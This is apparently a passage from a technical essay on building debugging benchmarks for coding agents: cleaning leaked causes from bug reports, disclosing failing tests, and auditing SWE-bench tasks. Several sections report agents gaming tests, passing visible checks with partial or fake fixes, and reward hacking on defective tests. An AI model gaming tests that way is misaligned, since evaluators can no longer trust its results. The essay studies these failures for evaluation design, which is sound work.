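| Sentence in the leaky report | Tier | What the designer does |
|---|---|---|
| My January invoice shows 300.00, but my orders add up to 310.00 | Observable | Keeps it |
| The missing order is for 10.00, and I placed it at 15:00 on 31 January | Observable | Keeps it |
| With debug logging on, the program prints "selecting orders before 31 January 00:00" | Runtime | Moves it to an evidence file |
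| The program compares each order with a cutoff that comes a day too early | Source | Deletes it |
| `period_end` returns the wrong date | Source | Deletes it |
| The bug arrived with the change that gave invoices and the tax report the same date code | Source | Replaces it with version numbers |
| The fault is in the date handling, not in the invoices | Source | Deletes it |
| The end of the period does not move on to the start of the next month | Source | Deletes it |

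This leaves a much shorter report:

> My January invoice shows 300.00, but my orders add up to 310.00. The missing order is for 10.00, and I placed it at 15:00 on 31 January. Version 4.1 gives the right total for the same orders, but version 4.2 does not.

The designer should run both versions before including the last sentence, because it has to describe something a user would see. The sentence still helps the agent a little, since the agent can look at what changed between the two versions.

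The date of the missing order is also a strong hint that the end of the month matters. The bug report should still include it, because the customer can see it and the agent may need it to reproduce the problem. Cutting observable facts just because they are useful would make the task harder without making it a better test of diagnosis. Whether the bug report should also mention the tax report depends on what the hidden tests require.

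After the rewrite, the model runs both scans again on the new description and the evidence files. The five researchers then review the result by hand and remove any leaks the scans missed.

### Evidence that stops short of the cause

The line from the debug log belongs in an evidence file. Yan and colleagues have separate rules for evidence files. The model that gathers the evidence may not open the solution document until it has drafted its files, so that it can't work backward from the answer.

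A file of runtime evidence contains a tool's raw output and the command that produced it, without commentary, so the log line can stay but the customer's sentence about the cutoff can't, even though the log supports it. The log shows a wrong date, and the agent still has to find out where the date came from.

The model may also include a note from searching the code. The note contains a source excerpt, usually 20 to 40 lines, and a hypothesis of one or two sentences. The hypothesis may suggest an area to investigate, but it must not name the defect, compare the faulty code with correct code, or trace the whole chain of causes.

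After drafting the files, the model reads the solution and checks them against it. It deletes or rewrites any file from which a reader could identify the exact function and change. It also confirms that the agent under test could run the same command and get the same output. Finally, it checks that the file includes the surrounding messages, because if the file contained only the line "selecting orders before 31 January 00:00", the agent would know that this line mattered.

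Under the three tiers, facts from the source code should not reach the agent at all, so the notes from the code don't fit well with them. One of the paper's examples gives a file, a line range and a function, and explains which value the code passes on. Such a note would fail every test for a symptom description. A designer who wants to measure the value of logs should leave these notes out.

### When the writer has seen the bug

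The descriptions in DDBench come from issues that people wrote about real failures. A language model that has seen the answer usually writes the description of an injected bug, as in SWE-smith.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-at-Scale*, use almost the same method. They trained a small model on 13,407 real bug fixes in reverse, so that it learned to turn correct code into faulty code. When a new bug makes a passing test fail, another model writes the report from the code change, the source of a failing test, the test's output and two sample reports. Its instructions are to describe the observed and expected behavior. The paper doesn't describe any check for leaks in the finished text.

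In *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (2025), the report's writer is even more closely involved with the bug. One model invents the bug, writes technical instructions for inserting it, and writes the user's report, all from a single prompt. The prompt includes a warning against too much detail in the report, but its example of excess detail is code that reproduces the issue, which a real user could well supply.

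Knowing the cause can subtly affect a report even if the writer follows an instruction not to reveal it. A customer knows about one missing order, but a writer who has seen the change to `period_end` may report that the program drops every order from the last day of every month. A user could observe this, but only after some investigation. The writer may also use an order at exactly midnight as its example, because that input most clearly distinguishes the correct code from the faulty code.

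The failing test can also reveal the cause. If the test calls `period_end` directly, a writer that turns it into steps to reproduce will name the function, even without calling it the cause. A customer would have created an invoice rather than called the function.

*SWE-Hub*, from a team at Baidu, addresses the problem partly through its choice of bugs. The paper notes that when an injected bug affects only the code around it, the report often includes implementation details that reveal the cause. Its Bug Agent therefore makes changes that cause failures elsewhere in the program. For example, it might change a default value that another module relies on. Because the symptoms then appear far from the fault, an accurate description of them reveals less about the cause.

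A second component, the Issue Agent, writes the report. The report must describe the expected and observed behavior, give steps to reproduce the problem, and include a small amount of evidence, such as a log. It must not name the changed function or file as the cause, propose a fix, or explain the failure in terms of the implementation. A filter rejects any report that breaks these rules. To keep reports from sounding alike, the Issue Agent writes some as a brief user, some as a maintainer who lists careful steps, and some as a person who mostly pastes logs. Where possible, it also writes a short program that reproduces the failure, and the system runs the program to check it.

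These rules are looser than DDBench's. They forbid naming the function as the cause, but not naming it in the steps to reproduce. They also allow logs and even the names of failing tests in the report, while DDBench puts logs and test output in the evidence files.

A safer method would be to hide the cause from the model that writes the report. In one version of their system, Chen and colleagues withhold information from a different model, the one that edits the code. They give it ordinary editing instructions without telling it that the edit is supposed to break something, so that it won't fall back on its own ideas about bugs. Similarly, a designer could let the report writer run the faulty program without seeing the change, and show the change only to the model that checks for leaks. DDBench's rule against opening the solution early applies the same logic, but only to the evidence files.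 None of these papers describes using the method for the report itself.

Low pass rates don't prove that a set of reports is free of leaks. Chen and colleagues tested four agents on tasks from the basic version of their system. The agents solved 32% to 48% of these tasks, compared with 70% to 97% of those in SWE-bench Verified. The new reports may reveal less about the cause, but the bugs may also be harder, or the reports may omit something that the tests require.

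For the paper's realism ratings, three software engineers compared each generated bug and its report with a real bug and its report. They chose the generated pair as more likely to occur in practice 55.9% of the time. They judged the bug and report together, so the ratings don't show whether the report alone reads as if its writer hadn't seen the code.

### Records that name the defect on purpose

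Some bug reports for AI evaluations should name the cause. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find bugs that nobody has pointed out to them. It uses 20 code repositories as they stood at the start of 2025 and 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. An agent searches the old code and lists the bugs it finds, and a language model compares that list with the known bugs.

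For each known bug, another model writes a record based on the fix, the commit message and any linked discussion. It is instructed to write as if it had just discovered the bug by reading the old code. The paper's example of a good title is "Off-by-one in `compile_loop` skips the final element of `bounds`", and the description gives the line number and the faulty expression.

All of this would be source information in DDBench, and the record would be useless as a debugging task. In PROBE it does no harm, because the agent never sees the record. The detail is also necessary for deciding whether two bugs match. They match if repairing the root cause of either would also repair the other, which would be hard to judge from symptoms because different faults can produce the same wrong output.

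The writer in PROBE may also mention the fix only in a separate field, not in the title or description. This kind of rule is not enough to keep a debugging task's description from revealing the cause. If the description explains that a loop stops one element too soon, any programmer who reads it will know what to change, even though it never mentions a fix.

### Whether cleaned reports are realistic

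The main objection to this cleaning, raised by Brand and Denain, is that real reports often contain diagnoses. If a designer removes them, the benchmark no longer resembles the work that agents do in practice, and it probably underestimates how often agents would succeed.

One reply is that most reports don't contain a diagnosis anyway. *SWE-Hub* states that real reports typically emphasize symptoms, but it gives no figures. *BenchChecker* (2026), which examines the credibility of bug-fixing benchmarks, offers some indirect evidence. It looks at 30 bugs that leading agents consistently failed to fix even though the models had seen the fixes. In 16 of them, the agents failed to find the faulty code, which the paper attributes to issue descriptions typically not indicating where it is. But the sample includes only bugs that agents failed to fix, so it probably underrepresents reports that do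 give the location.

Bug reports may also include diagnoses more often as software writes more of them. *LLM-Guided Issue Generation from Uncovered Code Segments* (2026) presents a tool that looks for bugs in code that a project's tests never run. The tool produced 10,467 issue reports for 13 Python projects, using a format that includes steps to reproduce and suggested fixes. If maintainers come to rely on such tools, an agent in ordinary use will often start with a proposed diagnosis, which may be wrong.

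A benchmark that tests diagnosis has to leave the cause out of the bug report, though benchmarks with other purposes may include it. A report without the cause is also realistic, since customers who can't read the code often send reports like it.

If the designer also discards bugs when cleaning reports, as DDBench does when the original discussion contains a diagnosis, the remaining bugs are a less representative sample, however natural their reports sound. A designer who can do twice as many runs could keep those bugs and test the agent on both the original and the cleaned report. The difference between the two pass rates would show how much the original wording had helped.

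### How well the filters work

None of these papers measures how many leaky reports its filter accepts or how many clean ones it rejects. The *SWE-Hub* paper calls its filter "lightweight" and doesn't explain how it recognizes a violation. Yan and colleagues explain their scans in detail but report no error rate. They also don't report how many leaks the five researchers found after the scans, which would have roughly indicated how many the scans missed.

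In DDBench, agents given only the symptoms failed on most of the hardest bugs, so those descriptions can't have given away the answer very often. Some individual descriptions could still have done so, especially for the easier bugs.

An audit in PROBE is a reason for caution about automatic checks in general, because it shows that a language model's judgment of a bug report can differ a lot from a person's. Paina and colleagues had a model look for incorrect records, such as those that describe a bug in the wrong place, and labeled a sample of 100 by hand without seeing the model's verdicts. The model rejected 17 of the 100 and the human review rejected 12, but only six records were in both groups. The audit checked for accuracy, not leaks, so these numbers don't apply to leak checks.

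Human reviewers who know the cause may not notice that a phrase gives it away, or may see a hint that no outsider would understand. The five researchers who checked DDBench had read the solutions, so they had to imagine what a developer who hadn't read them would know. A designer could instead ask developers who have never seen the code to read the report and name the likely fault.

A filter would also be fairly easy to measure directly. A designer could add one known leak of each kind to copies of clean reports and count how many the filter catches. Running the filter on the clean originals would show how often it raises a false alarm. Leaks spread across a whole report would probably be the hardest to catch, because no single sentence reveals the cause.

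## What naming the failing tests gives away

After cleaning the report, a designer still has to decide how much to reveal about the failing tests. SWE-bench hides them, while SWE-Hub allows their names in the report. On teams that write tests before code, developers start with the full failing test.

### Five levels of disclosure

Suppose the failing test for the invoice bug, which checks the customer's January total, is called `test_invoice_includes_last_day`. The table shows what each further level of disclosure adds.

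| The agent gets | Symptom | Desired behavior | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact that a test fails | An automated check can trigger the problem | Nothing | Nothing |
| The test's name | The invoice leaves out the last day | The invoice should include the last day | The invoice code, which is near the fault but does not contain it |
| The test's output | The total is 300.00 | The total should be 310.00 | The line of the test where the comparison failed |
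| The test's source code | The exact orders that trigger the problem | The exact condition for a pass | The functions that the test calls |
| Permission to run the test | Whether the problem remains after each edit | Whether the latest edit meets the condition | The path through the program, if the agent prints values along the way |

The customer reported one missing order, but the test name reveals that the problem affects the whole last day. The agent would otherwise have to work that out by experiment. If the developers had called the test `test_period_end_returns_next_month`, the name would reveal both the faulty function and the fix. A designer who discloses test names should therefore scan them for forbidden words, just as they scan the report.

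For the invoice bug, the output adds little, because the customer already gave both totals. Output is more informative when the program crashes. *ORACLE-SWE* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a list of the function calls that led to the fault. The list helped much more when it came from a crash than when the program had produced a wrong result without crashing. In many Python projects, a wrong result causes an error only inside the test, so the faulty code never appears in the output.

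How much a test's source code gives away depends on what the test calls. A direct call to `period_end` would point to the fault. Even tests of other features can help an agent. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had agents carry out a series of requests on the same project. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 succeeded 4 to 5 percentage points more often when the tests for earlier requests stayed visible, although the failing tests for the current request were hidden. The visible tests checked existing behavior, but they also contained names and conventions that the next request relied on.

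An agent that is allowed to run a test can normally see the output too, and it can read the source code if the test file is in its copy of the project. A designer who wants the agent only to run the test has to keep the file elsewhere and send back the result.

### A target that a shortcut can hit

A failing test is the most exact way a designer can state a requirement. The agent doesn't have to guess the expected result, and if it can run the test, it finds out immediately when an edit hasn't worked. But the test covers only one case, and an agent may stop as soon as that case passes.

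One example is the invoice shortcut, which moves the limit inside the invoice code instead of correcting `period_end`. The table compares the shortcut with the reference fix on the named test and two hidden tests.

| Test | Faulty code | Shortcut | Reference fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| `test_invoice_includes_last_day` | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| The January invoice omits an order from 00:00 on 1 February | Passes | Fails | Passes |
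| The January tax report includes the order from 15:00 on 31 January | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The named test even encourages the shortcut, because its name mentions only the invoice. Either hidden test would expose the mistake. The midnight test is fair without further explanation, since nobody expects a January invoice to include a February order, but the tax report test is fair only if the agent could have known that the tax report matters.

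Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, saw something similar when agents could run tests but not read them. Two agents had to rebuild a data table for web pages as a reusable library in a different framework, rather than repair a bug. Each agent made three attempts without tests and six in which it could run 222 tests but see only their names and whether each one passed.

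Without the tests, the agents wrote real but incomplete libraries, which passed 148 to 189 of the 222. One agent was allowed to run the tests but never did, and its library passed 161. In the other 11 runs with permission, the agents passed 221 or 222. But in seven of those runs, at least one of the four features that the researchers checked worked only in a demonstration program, while the library's own version was missing or unused. Claude also wrote 10 or 11 test files of its own in each run without the supplied tests, but none in the six runs with them. Eighteen runs are too few to show how common this is, but they do show that an agent can pass nearly all the visible tests even when parts of its library are missing or unused.

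A designer can give the agent a test and still score its repair another way. In *Agentic Bug Reproduction for Effective Automated Program Repair at Google* (2025), one agent writes a test that reproduces the bug. The researchers add this test to the faulty code and mention its path in the bug report. They score the repair with a separate test that the repair agent can't access.

A designer who uses both visible and hidden tests can measure the share of changes that pass every visible test but fail a hidden one. This share ranged from 5.6% to 18.8% in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), which studied newly written code rather than repairs. Allowing extra attempts didn't always help. In one experiment, all 55 of a model's programs passed the visible tests on the first try, so the model revised none of them, and five failed the hidden tests.

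### How much a supplied test helps

Li and colleagues compared failing tests with four other kinds of information: the exact lines to edit, the function calls that lead to the fault, the functions that the reference fix uses, and the existing tests that must keep passing. They gave each kind separately to SWE-agent on tasks from three benchmarks. For the failing tests, the agent got their names, their source code and a command to run them.

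The failing tests helped agents most on every benchmark, even more than the exact lines to edit. So a designer who deletes the location cues from a report but supplies the failing test has probably made the task easier overall. The agents had instructions to trust the information fully, which may have increased all the effects.

Most of the benefit seems to come from knowing the requirement. When Li and colleagues replaced the tests' source code with a plain-language summary of the required behavior, the tests' contribution fell by only 4%. Bruno and colleagues found no clear benefit when a bug report stated the expected behavior, but the people who wrote those reports had not seen the scoring tests, whereas Li and colleagues' summaries came from the tests. A designer could therefore provide much of the help by describing the required behavior while keeping the test hidden.

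Agents find it hard to write such a test themselves. Li and colleagues found that only 20.5% of the agent-written tests they examined fully reproduced the problem, while 55.5% missed some cases. In the remaining cases, the test failed to reproduce the problem or the agent couldn't work out how to run the project.

*TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) compared repairing code with supplied tests and with tests written by a model. Its system edits the code, runs the failing tests, debugs each remaining failure and tries again. On SWE-bench Verified, it passed 94.3% of tasks with the developers' tests, but only 68.0% when a model had to write the tests first. On the tasks where all of the model's tests were valid, meaning they failed on the faulty code and passed with the reference fix, the system passed 93.3%. Those tasks were probably easier than average. Still, a supplied test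 clearly removes much of the work, and some of that work is diagnosis, because an agent has to understand a bug to reproduce it.

The 94.3% is not comparable with an ordinary SWE-bench score because the system could run the same tests that scored it. Three programmers read the 800 runs from this experiment and a similar one, and found seven in which the system had gamed the tests by making them pass without solving the problem. Han and colleagues counted those seven as failures. But the reviewers were looking for attempts to trick the tests, so they may not have counted an honest partial fix like the invoice shortcut.

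Saying that an agent "had the tests" is also too vague to describe an experiment. When Han and colleagues compared their system with others, they gave SWE-agent the names of the failing tests and put the test files in its copy of the project. It passed 49.0% of the tasks. Agentless, which follows a fixed series of steps, also got the source code in its instructions, and the researchers used the tests to choose among up to 40 proposed changes. It passed 61.0%. The systems differ in other ways, so the 12-point gap doesn't measure the value of the extra disclosure, but anyone comparing the scores needs to know about that disclosure.

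A failing test can replace the report. Yang and colleagues took 600 SWE-smith tasks made by undoing old fixes and described each one in four ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 390 successful runs with the source code and output of one failing test, 328 with a report written by a language model, 319 with the original issue, and 259 with a fixed template.

They then trained a small model on 259 successful runs of each kind and tested both versions on SWE-bench Verified with ordinary reports. The model trained on runs with a failing test tried to reproduce the bug in 127 of 500 tasks, compared with 379 for the model trained on runs with generated reports. The two models solved about the same share of tasks (7.3% and 7.7%), so trying to reproduce the bug less often had little measurable effect on success. The difference matters more to a designer who wants to observe debugging, because an agent that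 starts with a failing test has less reason to reproduce the bug itself.

Seeing the tests doesn't make every task easy. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), agents build a whole project from a written description. Showing them all the scoring tests raised scores substantially, but not above 60%. Most bug repairs involve far less code, so finding the missing requirement is a larger part of the difficulty.

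### Tests that cover only part of the bug

The large gains above came from tests that developers had written for the actual fix. Tests that a tool generates from the bug report are much less useful. In *SWE-Doctor*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran mini-swe-agent with GPT-5.4 on 100 bugs from SWE-bench Verified. The agent normally starts by writing its own test, and it fixed 74 bugs this way. When the researchers replaced that step with each of three specialized test generators, the agent fixed 71, 71 and 73. The differences are small enough to be chance, but there is no sign of an improvement.

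Depending on the generator, between 30 and 58 of the 100 generated tests were wrong, failing even on the reference fix. The agent fixed two or three fewer of the bugs with wrong tests than before. Valid tests hardly helped. On the bugs that had one, the change ranged from one fewer fix to two more.

A Django bug shows one reason. Django's admin pages displayed Chinese text in a certain kind of field as codes instead of readable characters, both in an editable form and on a read-only page. The generated test checked only the form, so the agent fixed the form's code, saw the test pass and submitted its change. The read-only page still showed the codes, much as the tax report stays wrong after the invoice shortcut.

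Guo and colleagues responded by generating a test for each behavior requested in the report. Their system also runs the tests in a debugger and gives the agent the resulting observations, so the agent can use a failing test as evidence about the cause as well as a target. This raised the average pass rate across five models from 73.7% to 75.7% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 50.5% to 59.4% on the harder SWE-bench Pro. A designer can apply the same idea to scoring by including at least one hidden test for each behavior mentioned in the report.

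There is some evidence that additional scoring tests catch partial fixes. In *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability*, Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) studied five repair agents on SWE-bench Verified, using the older models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All five solved tasks with two to five failing tests significantly less often than tasks with only one. The two groups had nearly the same mix of estimated difficulty, so Ceka and colleagues conclude that the extra tests screened out plausible but wrong changes.

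That interpretation is reasonable, but there is another. A bug with several failing tests may need changes to several behaviors, and rough estimates of developer time may not capture the extra work. Scoring the same changes with one test and then with all of them could settle this.

The same study measured more directly how often an agent's own test misleads it. With SWE-agent, 17% to 26% of the submitted changes passed the agent's own test but failed the scoring tests. For Agentless, the figure was 4% to 5%, partly because fewer of its changes passed its own tests.

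### Auditing the passes

Even a designer who writes extra hidden tests can't predict every shortcut. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead creates new tests based on what an agent submitted. For each change that passed, a language model lists the requirements in the task description and looks for any that the change may violate. It writes a test for each suspected violation and keeps the test only if the reference fix passes it. A second model rejects any test that demands something the task description doesn't ask for. If the agent's change fails a test that survives both checks, the pass no longer counts.

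Applied to the invoice shortcut, this method would probably accept the midnight test. It would probably reject the tax report test if the customer had complained only about an invoice. When a description leaves behavior unclear, Yao and colleagues treat that as a fault in the description, not in the agent's change. Such an audit can make up for missing tests but not for a requirement the description leaves out.

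An audit of 4,487 passes from five benchmarks overturned 34.4% of them, lowering the overall pass rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. Most of these passes came from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long engineering projects, where the audit overturned 43.5%, compared with 29.2% for SWE-bench Pro and 7.6% for SWE-bench Verified. Since SWE-bench Verified consists mostly of bug reports, 7.6% is a better guide to debugging tasks than the overall 34.4%. Language models write and judge the new tests, so some of the overturned passes may have been correct.

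Yao and colleagues also tried cheaper methods on three of the benchmarks. Extra tests that a model wrote from the task alone caught only 13.4% of the bad passes that the full audit had found. A cheaper version of the audit examined up to three of the agents' changes per task and ran the resulting tests on all the others. It caught 72.4% of those bad passes at about 15% of the cost. However, of the passes that the cheaper version overturned, the full audit overturned only about half, mainly because of unclear task descriptions. A designer should therefore look at some real submissions before settling on the hidden tests, and check each new test against the report before using it on every agent.

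### When the test itself is wrong

A wrong test does more harm if the agent can see it, because the agent may give up a correct fix to satisfy it. Han and colleagues note that their system can't correct a bad test and keeps trying until it runs out of attempts. Running the tests on the reference fix catches any that reject it, but misses those that reject only other valid solutions. OpenAI found tests that reject valid solutions in its audits of SWE-bench.

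*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) studied how agents respond to defective tests, using nine programming-contest problems whose automated checks rejected valid solutions or contained wrong data. Eight models tried each problem five times under each of four conditions, for 360 runs per condition. The table shows how often the models gamed the tests.

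| What the agent had | Runs in which it gamed the tests |
|---|---|
| Neither a reporting tool nor a policy | 23.6% |
| A tool for reporting a defective test | 15.0% |
| A written policy against gaming tests | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

The agents filed 154 reports, 153 of which identified the real defect. Reporting didn't replace solving the problem, since the solve rate was 50.6% with neither measure and 52.5% with both. Gomez judged solutions with separate checks because the original checks were unreliable.

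The agents often noticed a problem without mentioning it in their answers. Across these runs and another 360 with only a one-line instruction, 1,800 in total, they raised a concern about the tests in their visible reasoning or code comments in 797 runs, but in the submitted solution in only 213. A designer who looks only at the final code would miss most of these warnings. If the agent has a way to report a suspect test, the designer can check that test before counting the run as a failure.

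These results come from a narrow set of cases. Gomez included only models that had gamed the tests in at least 8% of the initial runs, so 23.6% is not a typical rate. Gomez also told agents that reporting was always better than gaming, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the tool from that of the advice. Agents had the reporting tool only on problems with a real defect, so the study didn't measure how often they would blame a sound test for their own mistake. A designer who adds a reporting tool should also offer it on tasks with sound tests and count the false alarms.

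## Withholding the cause while stating the required behavior

Even a correct hidden test is unfair if it checks something the bug report never mentions. Designers who thoroughly remove clues to the cause from their reports are especially likely to create this problem, because the sentence that reveals the fix may also be the only one that describes what the software should do.

### Causes, recoverable facts and hidden requirements

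The report "My January invoice is wrong" gives an agent too little to work from. The agent could create the invoice, but it wouldn't know which order was missing or what total the customer expected. The cleaned report from earlier is much better because it gives two totals and the date of the missing order. It still leaves a lot out, and whether that is fair depends on how the agent could find each omitted detail.

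The designer leaves out the cause on purpose. Finding out that `period_end` returns a date one day early is the agent's job.

The agent can work out other missing facts from the code. The report doesn't specify which month an order from exactly 00:00 on 1 February belongs to, but the invoice code selects orders before the limit. Once the limit is right, the order belongs to February, so a hidden test can fairly check that the January invoice omits it.

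Now suppose the company's staff enter each day's phone orders in one batch at midnight, and the company counts them toward the day that just ended. The developers' fix follows this rule, so the hidden test passes only if the January invoice includes the order from 00:00 on 1 February. If neither the report nor the code mentions the rule, an agent that corrects `period_end` will fail the test. Such a task is underspecified, meaning its tests require something a solver can't work out from the report or the code.

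The designer should either drop that test or add a sentence such as "An order entered at exactly midnight counts toward the day that has just ended." This describes the desired behavior without revealing where the fault is, and a programmer could implement it in several ways.

DDBench's three tiers don't help with this decision. They sort facts by how someone could learn them from the faulty program, and nobody can observe a rule that the program doesn't follow yet.

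### What people leave out of real requests

In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) wanted to find out how much these omissions matter, so they first looked at what people write to coding agents. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions between developers and agents, and kept only the first request in each session. After removing requests that people hadn't written themselves, such as plans generated by an agent, they had 718 left.

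GPT-5.4 then sorted the content of each request into fields. A request to fix a bug can have a problem statement, desired behavior, reproduction steps, environment and additional information. A feature request can have a problem statement, a motivation and additional information.

Of the real requests, 88% contained only a problem statement and, in some cases, additional information such as a link, compared with 7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Among the fields for bug fixes, the gap was widest for desired behavior, which appeared in 5.4% of real requests and 73.5% of the benchmarks' bug reports.

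The 88% figure probably understates how much information users give. A person in a live session can add details after a bad first attempt, and the analysis excludes those later messages. Some problem statements also imply the desired behavior. For example, a report that a server crashes on empty input implies that it should at least stop crashing.

Kim and colleagues then built 381 task families from the two benchmarks, 192 for bug fixes and 189 for feature requests. All versions of a task in a family have the same code, tests and reference fix, but their reports contain different fields. GPT-5.4 first divided the original text among the fields without changing the wording, then rephrased it in the casual style of real requests. The researchers used only tasks that had text for every field, except that they filled in the environment field themselves for 101 bug fixes.

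Kim and colleagues imitated real use by giving agents only the problem statement in about three quarters of the families and including the additional information in the rest. Seven models, using mini-swe-agent, attempted these reports and the originals three times each. All seven did worse on the realistic reports, by 4.0 to 8.0 percentage points. The mean drop was 6.4 points overall, 9.1 for bug fixes and 3.7 for feature requests. Kim and colleagues suggest that the drop was smaller for feature requests because their problem statements already describe what the software should do.

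The shorter reports also changed the ranking: MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, passing a model that cost about two and a half times as much per task. The seven models did not include the strongest of the time, such as GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, which may be better at inferring what a user wants.

### Removing one field at a time

The overall drop doesn't show which missing field caused it, so Kim and colleagues removed the fields in turn for four of the models. The table shows the average pass rate of those four on the 192 bug fixes.

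| Fields in the report | Average pass rate | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 56.2% | |
| Without additional information | 54.5% | −1.8 |
| Also without environment | 55.1% | +0.7 |
| Also without reproduction steps | 54.4% | −0.7 |
| Also without desired behavior (problem statement only) | 46.4% | −8.0 |

Removing additional information, environment and reproduction steps lowered scores by 1.8 points in total. Removing desired behavior lowered them by 8.0 points, a statistically significant drop for each of the four models. The casual rephrasing made no difference on average, so the writing style doesn't explain the drop.

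Stating the desired behavior probably helps even when a report contains other fields. The earlier runs could not show this because they removed desired behavior last, when nothing else was left to make up for it. In further runs with two DeepSeek models, adding desired behavior to five different combinations of the other fields always raised the pass rate, by 6.4 to 10.4 points. These differences imply pass rates of about 51% and 49% for reports with every field except desired behavior. Reports with only a problem statement and desired behavior were much shorter but had higher pass rates, about 57% and 53%.

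### What the eight points measure

Part of the loss could come from removing leaked answers. The instructions for sorting the text have no field for suggested fixes or locations. They define desired behavior as "what should have happened instead of the bug" and put anything that doesn't clearly fit another field under additional information. Under these rules, "change the last line of `period_end`" belongs in additional information, and removing that field made little difference.

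Many suggested fixes sound like desired behavior. For example, "`period_end` should return the start of the next month" describes what should have happened but also reveals what to change. GPT-5.4 could reasonably have put this sentence under desired behavior, and the human checks wouldn't have caught it because the reviewers judged only whether text matched the definition of its field. Kim and colleagues don't report how many such sentences there were.

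Some of the loss could also come from tasks becoming underspecified. Kim and colleagues merged SWE-Bench Pro's requirement lists, which describe what the tests check, with the problem statements before dividing the text into fields. Removing the desired behavior field therefore removed some requirements that an agent may have had no other way to learn. At least 45% of the 381 families come from SWE-Bench Pro, because all the non-Python tasks do. Comparing the loss on SWE-Bench Pro with the loss on SWE-bench Verified, which has no such lists, would help separate the two explanations.

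The eight points are still good evidence that a designer shouldn't carelessly delete the description of desired behavior, but weaker evidence that a typical user would gain eight points by adding a sentence about it, because the user hasn't seen the tests.

The requirement lists may also explain an apparent conflict with Bruno and colleagues, who found no clear effect from deleting expected behavior together with the steps to reproduce. The reports in that comparison still contained suggested fixes and locations, which could have made up for the loss. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the same deletion also had little effect when the fixes and locations had already been removed.

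The two studies removed different text. Bruno and colleagues labeled suggested fixes separately, so those fixes stayed in the reports when the expected behavior was deleted. Their reports all came from SWE-bench Verified, where the expected behavior is whatever a user wrote, often just the opposite of the complaint. If a report says that the invoice omits an order, deleting "it should include the order" removes little information. The requirement lists in SWE-Bench Pro, however, contain details that nobody could infer from the complaint. Li and colleagues' experiment fits this explanation, since agents given a plain-language summary of the tests did nearly as well as agents given the tests themselves.

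Chance may also play a part. Bruno and colleagues' experiment covered 65 bugs, and its confidence interval leaves room for a moderate loss.

### Screening reports before a benchmark's release

Designers need some way to tell whether a report says enough. For the 2024 screening that produced SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* asked developers to imagine that they had the issue and the full codebase but couldn't ask anyone for clarification. They then rated the issue from 0 to 3:

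- 0 means that it is clear what a successful solution requires.
- 1 means that there are blanks to fill in, but also a sensible interpretation.
- 2 means that the issue is vague and it is unclear what success would look like.
- 3 means that it is almost impossible to understand the task without more information.

A report can omit facts that are in the code and still get a good rating, because the developer has the code too. The cleaned invoice report would probably get a 0 or a 1, while "My January invoice is wrong" would get a 2 or a 3.

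Developers rated the tests on a separate scale, from 0 for tests that accept every valid solution to 3 for tests that check for something other than what the issue describes. The rating is needed because a report can seem clear to a reader who hasn't seen the tests. Nobody reading the invoice report would guess that it lacked a rule about phone orders. The instructions told developers to watch for function names, variable names and error messages that the reference fix introduced and the issue never mentioned.

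Under the same instructions, developers estimating the difficulty of a very ambiguous issue were to assume that someone had clarified what the solution must achieve, but that the engineer still had to work out how to achieve it. A report for a debugging task should likewise state what the fix must achieve and leave out how.

This screening missed many faults. For its later audit, OpenAI chose 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found about 82 faulty tasks, so at least about 16% of the whole benchmark was faulty.

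In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details. One task was to make Pyreverse, which draws diagrams of Python code, read type hints (notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds). The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the developers wrote as part of their fix. That name isn't in the report, so a solution that draws the right diagram fails if its function is called something else. Adding the name to the report would make the task fair but would also reveal part of the developers' design. A better remedy would be a test that checks the diagram.

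In another 18.8%, the tests checked behavior that the report didn't describe. In one SymPy task, the bug report says that the function `nthroot_mod` misses one solution of an equation. The developers' change fixed this and two other issues, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the reported issue and then failed the tests for the other two. The designer could add the other two symptoms to the report or delete their tests.

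### Auditing SWE-Bench Pro

After that audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, whose requirement lists are supposed to prevent such mismatches. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation later in 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken.

An automatic filter examined each task's instructions, its tests and models' attempts at it, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In the first review, agents with access to the code investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the second, five software engineers judged each task and found 249 broken (34.1%).

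OpenAI counts a prompt as underspecified only if the hidden tests enforce a requirement that is "not reasonably inferable". An agent can often resolve an apparent ambiguity in the report by reading nearby code and checking the project's conventions. A reviewer without the agents' access to the code would therefore have flagged too many tasks.

OpenAI's 30% figure includes thin reports, tests that demand unstated implementation details, tests that check too little, and prompts that point toward the wrong behavior. Tests that check too little make a task easier. The benchmark's top score had risen to 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. The true share of broken tasks could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged.

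In OpenAI's main example, the task is to convert table-of-contents entries to text, and the prompt specifies the format down to individual spaces. The prompt's examples begin with one space, but the hidden tests expect two, so an agent that follows the instructions exactly will fail. More detail would not have helped. A designer has to check each stated requirement against the tests, and running the prompt's examples through the reference fix would have exposed this mistake.

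### Requirements that an agent should infer

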